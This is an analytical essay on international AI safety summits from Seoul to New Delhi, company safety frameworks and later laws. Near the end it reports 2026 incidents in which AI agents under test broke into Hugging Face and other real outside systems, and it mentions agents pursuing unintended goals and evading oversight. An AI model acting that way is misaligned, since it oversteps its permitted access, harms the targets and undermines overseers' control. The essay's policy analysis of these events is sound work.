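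The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing proposals for shared thresholds, for discussion before the French summit. They named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China attended but is not among the signatories. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on where risks become severe. Neither group promised that crossing a threshold would lead to regulatory action.

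### What the companies published

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit's programme included no follow-up on their pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks that March. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

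The number then stopped growing. METR still counted 12 in December 2025, and Williams and Freund had the same total in March 2026. The total for late 2026 is slightly uncertain because of IBM. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes IBM as having only summarised its existing practices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey from November 2026, lists a document called "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", which may or may not be that summary.

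The table combines METR's list of signatories with its analysis of their frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

| Published by the signatory | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting development | 8 | Anthropic, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Framework without such conditions | 4 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
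| Partial or different document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Fewer than half of the signatories had published conditions for halting development, the part of the pledge that made headlines, and those conditions vary a great deal. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Nvidia mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". OpenAI would halt development at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but its chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decisions on release and can accept any remaining risk.

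None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But five of the eight companies that had failed to publish were based elsewhere.

Independent reviewers criticized the frameworks that did appear. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

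Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry, and they graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science cannot explain all of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and several measured their risk against competitors', which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

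The reviews support Garfinkel's argument to some extent, since outsiders could compare the companies and name those that fell short. But publicity did not produce the missing frameworks. The record on an earlier promise is similar. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored a slightly different group of 16 companies on the safeguards they had promised in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. Voluntary promises seem to work best on companies that already invest in safety, which are probably not the companies that most need rules.

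Companies also revise their frameworks, which makes the frameworks harder to check. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these documents, includes the changelog for a separate framework that Anthropic keeps to comply with the law. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in June 2026 and again in July. When the researchers collected the documents, the earlier versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them, so readers could see Anthropic's description of the changes but not compare the texts.

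### From pledges to laws

The EU's AI Act has since made part of the pledge compulsory for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, define measurable risk levels, and proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. These terms are close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, but a regulator checks that developers follow them.

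California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also covers their internal use of models, which the Seoul text omitted, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fine depends on what the company wrote, the law may also encourage vague frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks.

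Sloan and Bengio were therefore right that voluntary promises needed legal backing, and Hendrycks was right that the promises would help to shape the law. But these laws cover only some jurisdictions, and they do not solve the problem Anthropic raised about competitors. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if risks outpaced human oversight.

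The American government has returned to voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, raises the same question as the Seoul pledge about what happens if a company breaks its word.

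## Paris and the change from safety to action

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks. In his Eye on AI column from Paris, Kahn argued that France, the host, had pushed safety aside in favour of investment and faster adoption. He was right about the summit as a whole, but wrong to write that the final statement didn't mention safety. He also explained Britain's refusal to sign the statement without giving Britain's own reasons.

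### Kahn's evidence

Kahn remembered Bletchley as "decidedly sober". Paris seemed to him more like a festival, with corporate side events and a late-night dance party at the French foreign ministry. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped plan Bletchley, told a panel that it was exciting to see the French team "blowing it up". Clifford meant this as a compliment, but Kahn noted that people worried about catastrophe might not hear it as one.

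He had better evidence than the parties. France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name, and the organisers had limited discussion of safety to a few sessions within "Trust in AI", one of five tracks. Macron kept urging everyone to go "faster and faster" while executives at leading companies were predicting human-level AI within two to five years.

Other accounts support him. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank, describes organisations hastily booking hotels around Paris for presentations on security threats and company frameworks. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. According to CSIS, companies that had written safety frameworks used the main stage to show new products. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces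 "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

Kahn wrote that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction" in her opening address. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", which is more ambiguous because it doesn't name existential risk. But Ó hÉigeartaigh understood the address as Kahn did, and it is hard to see what else Bouverot could have meant by science fiction at a successor to Bletchley.

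JD Vance, the US vice president, was much plainer, saying he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kahn used neither line, although they would have been his best quotations. He instead summarised Vance's four policies: keeping American AI the "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and using it to create jobs.

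Kahn also reported that Vance accused companies asking for regulation of wanting rules that would lock out their competitors. Vance did ask for international rules, but ones that would foster AI and not strangle it. The two European laws he singled out cover online content and personal data, and were not written for the severe risks discussed at Bletchley. His speech is good evidence of American policy, but France had set the summit's agenda long before he spoke.

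### What the Paris statement says about safety

The final statement does use the word "safety", although Kahn wrote that safety "didn't make an appearance" in it and CSIS had much the same impression. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website contains the word four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and twice calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there.

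That paragraph notes a commitment without adding to it. Its only promises are to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or the shared risk thresholds that 27 countries and the EU had hoped to discuss before Paris. The signatories were a little more specific on other subjects. They launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on work. Kahn would have been right if he had written that the statement contained no new commitment on severe risks.

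Transformer's *Leaked* describes a draft that, as early as 30 January, barely mentioned risks and had no plan for following up the earlier summits.

Counts of the signatories differ. Kahn wrote that 61 "other countries" signed, but the Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, a total of 60. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Some signatories may have joined late, and some sources seem to have counted the regional bodies as countries. The Canadian list includes China and India but not Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia or Turkey, which had all joined the Bletchley Declaration. Most coverage mentioned only the absence of the United States and Britain.

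Kahn thought that words such as "diversity", "inclusive" and "sustainable" had guaranteed that the United States would refuse to sign the statement. It probably had other reasons too. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US government had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk. If the report is correct, the United States shares some responsibility for the omission that upset safety advocates most.

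### Why Britain refused to sign

According to Kahn, Britain stayed out "largely because the U.S. wouldn't sign", apparently to avoid antagonising the Trump administration. He named no source for this, and Downing Street had denied it about an hour and a half before his column appeared. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quoted a spokesman: "This isn't about the US." The government said it had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security.

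Ministers kept to this explanation. In March, Clark (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that Britain had tried to agree on a text but could not accept every part of it. That July, Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

Ministers normally repeat an agreed line, so the repetition proves little. But the objection is consistent with the text, which never mentions national security, and with the government's decision days later to rename its safety institute. Britain also signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce, so it did not object to France's themes in general.

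But governments often sign statements they find vague, and Britain had written a vague one at Bletchley. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, supported the refusal and was pleased that it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

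Kahn's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and both motives may have played a part. He should still have given the official explanation so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Tegmark and Amodei

Kahn quoted Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as calling the summit "a tremendous missed opportunity" and the lack of safety measures in the statement "a recipe for disaster". But Tegmark had told Fortune earlier that leaders would regulate AI once they recognised that uncontrollable AI threatened their own power. This argument is more robust than an appeal to politicians' concern for humanity because it relies only on their self-interest.

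Kahn wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei "hinted at disappointment", but this understates the criticism, since Anthropic too called the summit a "missed opportunity" in the full statement on its website. Amodei expected AI systems to resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the risks.

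Fortune's readers would have benefited from knowing about that last request, because Vance was accusing companies of wanting regulation for their own advantage, while Amodei, who heads one, was asking for enforcement. But Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI and pay more attention to controlling the supply of chips, so his position was not simply the opposite of Vance's.

### The case for a wider agenda

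France had reasonable grounds for shifting the focus from safety to action. Bouverot told AFP that "a few large players from a few countries" were driving AI's development and that France wanted a more inclusive approach, according to Rojas's preview. She promised a tone that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive". Most of the countries represented in Paris had no frontier developer to regulate, so it was reasonable for them to care more about access to the technology and its effects on jobs. Critics of Bletchley had complained that it neglected such issues.

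The wider agenda also produced some arguments. Kahn described a panel at which Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, and Christy Hoffman, leader of the union federation UNI Global, asked for workers to have a say in how employers deploy AI, though neither wanted to block it. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, objected that unions and management negotiate contracts only every few years, while managers could barely predict AI's development a few months ahead. He argued that a company might ruin itself by committing to one approach for years. Kahn thought both sides had a point and needed some way to cooperate outside the contract process, though he couldn't say what it would be.

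The summit did little to settle such questions. A new foundation for public-interest AI received a $400 million endowment, but union leaders complained of a lack of concrete steps, and a new coalition on sustainable AI had no clear targets. Clifford had praised France for including risks such as bias, but the final statement never uses the word "bias". Investment plans of €109 billion for France and €200 billion for Europe overshadowed the rest of the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of current harms "notably muted", so people who cared about those harms gained less than they might have hoped when catastrophic risk became a lower priority.

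MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the demotion of safety for a different reason. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that politicians had adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term that let them discuss real dangers while placating people who feared human extinction. He considered those fears a distraction from risks that developers could already test for, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, and help for non-experts making chemical or biological weapons. He wanted government institutes to continue testing for these risks and for bias. He regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the summit declaration, because he thought their signatures would have helped to marginalise speculative risks permanently.

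This is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for the Paris statement. The statement promises action on only one of MacCarthy's three examples, disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks had been central at Bletchley and Seoul, so the new agenda sidelined much of what he wanted to keep. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green were more consistent in *The Paris AI Summit*. They welcomed the move away from existential threats but still called the summit a missed opportunity.

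MacCarthy's distinction also depends on loss of control remaining speculative. Kahn already disagreed in February 2025, citing "mounting empirical evidence" that AI agents (models that act for a user) could pursue their goals in ways the user did not intend.

### Walt's article on European start-ups

Two days after Kahn's column, Walt used the summit to ask whether Europe would always trail the United States and China in the AI business. The people she met gave several reasons why it might. Nicolas Miailhe, a founder of the Paris start-up PRISM Eval, thought Europeans were good at research but lacked "the capitalistic firepower". Emmanuel Candès, a French mathematician at Stanford, said American universities gave young people the freedom and money to pursue their own ideas. Investors and executives also blamed EU regulation, or at least founders' belief that it would limit their growth.

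Some of the article's best evidence is where the speakers had based their companies. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, urged entrepreneurs at Station F, a Paris technology hub, to think globally. His company had started there and then put its main headquarters in New York. Antoine Blondeau, a French investor, recommended European stock markets to the same crowd, but his firm was based in San Francisco.

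Walt's subject suited Fortune's readers, but her article does not mention the dispute over safety. Kahn credits her with a quotation from a side event on safety, so she had attended at least one.

On the day of publication, when Fortune last updated the page, it apparently removed quotations covered by the Chatham House Rule. The editor's note does not identify the session they came from. It may have been the invitation-only breakfast at the National Assembly, since Walt still reports the views of entrepreneurs there without naming them, as the rule allows. The correction gives no reason to doubt the rest of the article.

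### New Delhi and the two forecasts

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title. Kahn had told Fortune's readers that India would be the next host, but not what the summit's focus would be. Some European officials had told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end because Paris had achieved so little. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the series would continue without Bletchley's agenda, and he wanted a separate process for safety. He thought that combining extreme risks with economic growth and inclusion would water down all three. The UN dialogue on AI governance that the Paris signatories had endorsed has now begun. At its opening session, Bengio said that the continuing growth of AI's intelligence "sounds like science fiction, but it's a real possibility", according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

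Kahn's column also reported two forecasts that we can now check. More than one safety expert told him that international governance might not progress until a "freak out moment", when AI agents caused harm or showed how easily they could. Some thought that moment might come within a year.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 17 months after the Paris summit, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the only company that had signed the Paris statement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 agents took part. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models. The experts had correctly predicted this kind of incident, and the dates some of them gave were only a few months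 too early.

The prediction about governance is harder to judge. Much of the official response was national. The White House obtained its voluntary accord with six companies in September, and California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. France's new Paris Call is international but has no means of enforcement. The most important diplomatic development, talks between the United States and China, began with an agreement in May. That was before the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have been the original cause.

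Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said at the side event Walt attended that it was "difficult to hold a very optimistic view" of future US–China cooperation on AI safety. Events justified this for more than a year, until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with President Xi Jinping to open an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments had last held such a dialogue in May 2024.

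Fortune followed this up in September with Roytburg's (2026) *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, which reported that the countries had held their "first AI dialogue" even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. This was the first of the renewed talks; the countries had also held talks before. When Xi visited the White House that week, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two still agreed to create a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

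Xiao had become slightly more hopeful by then. Both governments had begun to treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but the US treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Alibaba had banned staff from using Claude after a Chinese security database listed a "backdoor" in it. Xiao suggested starting with emergency contacts in each government, because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack and officials might have little time to tell the difference.
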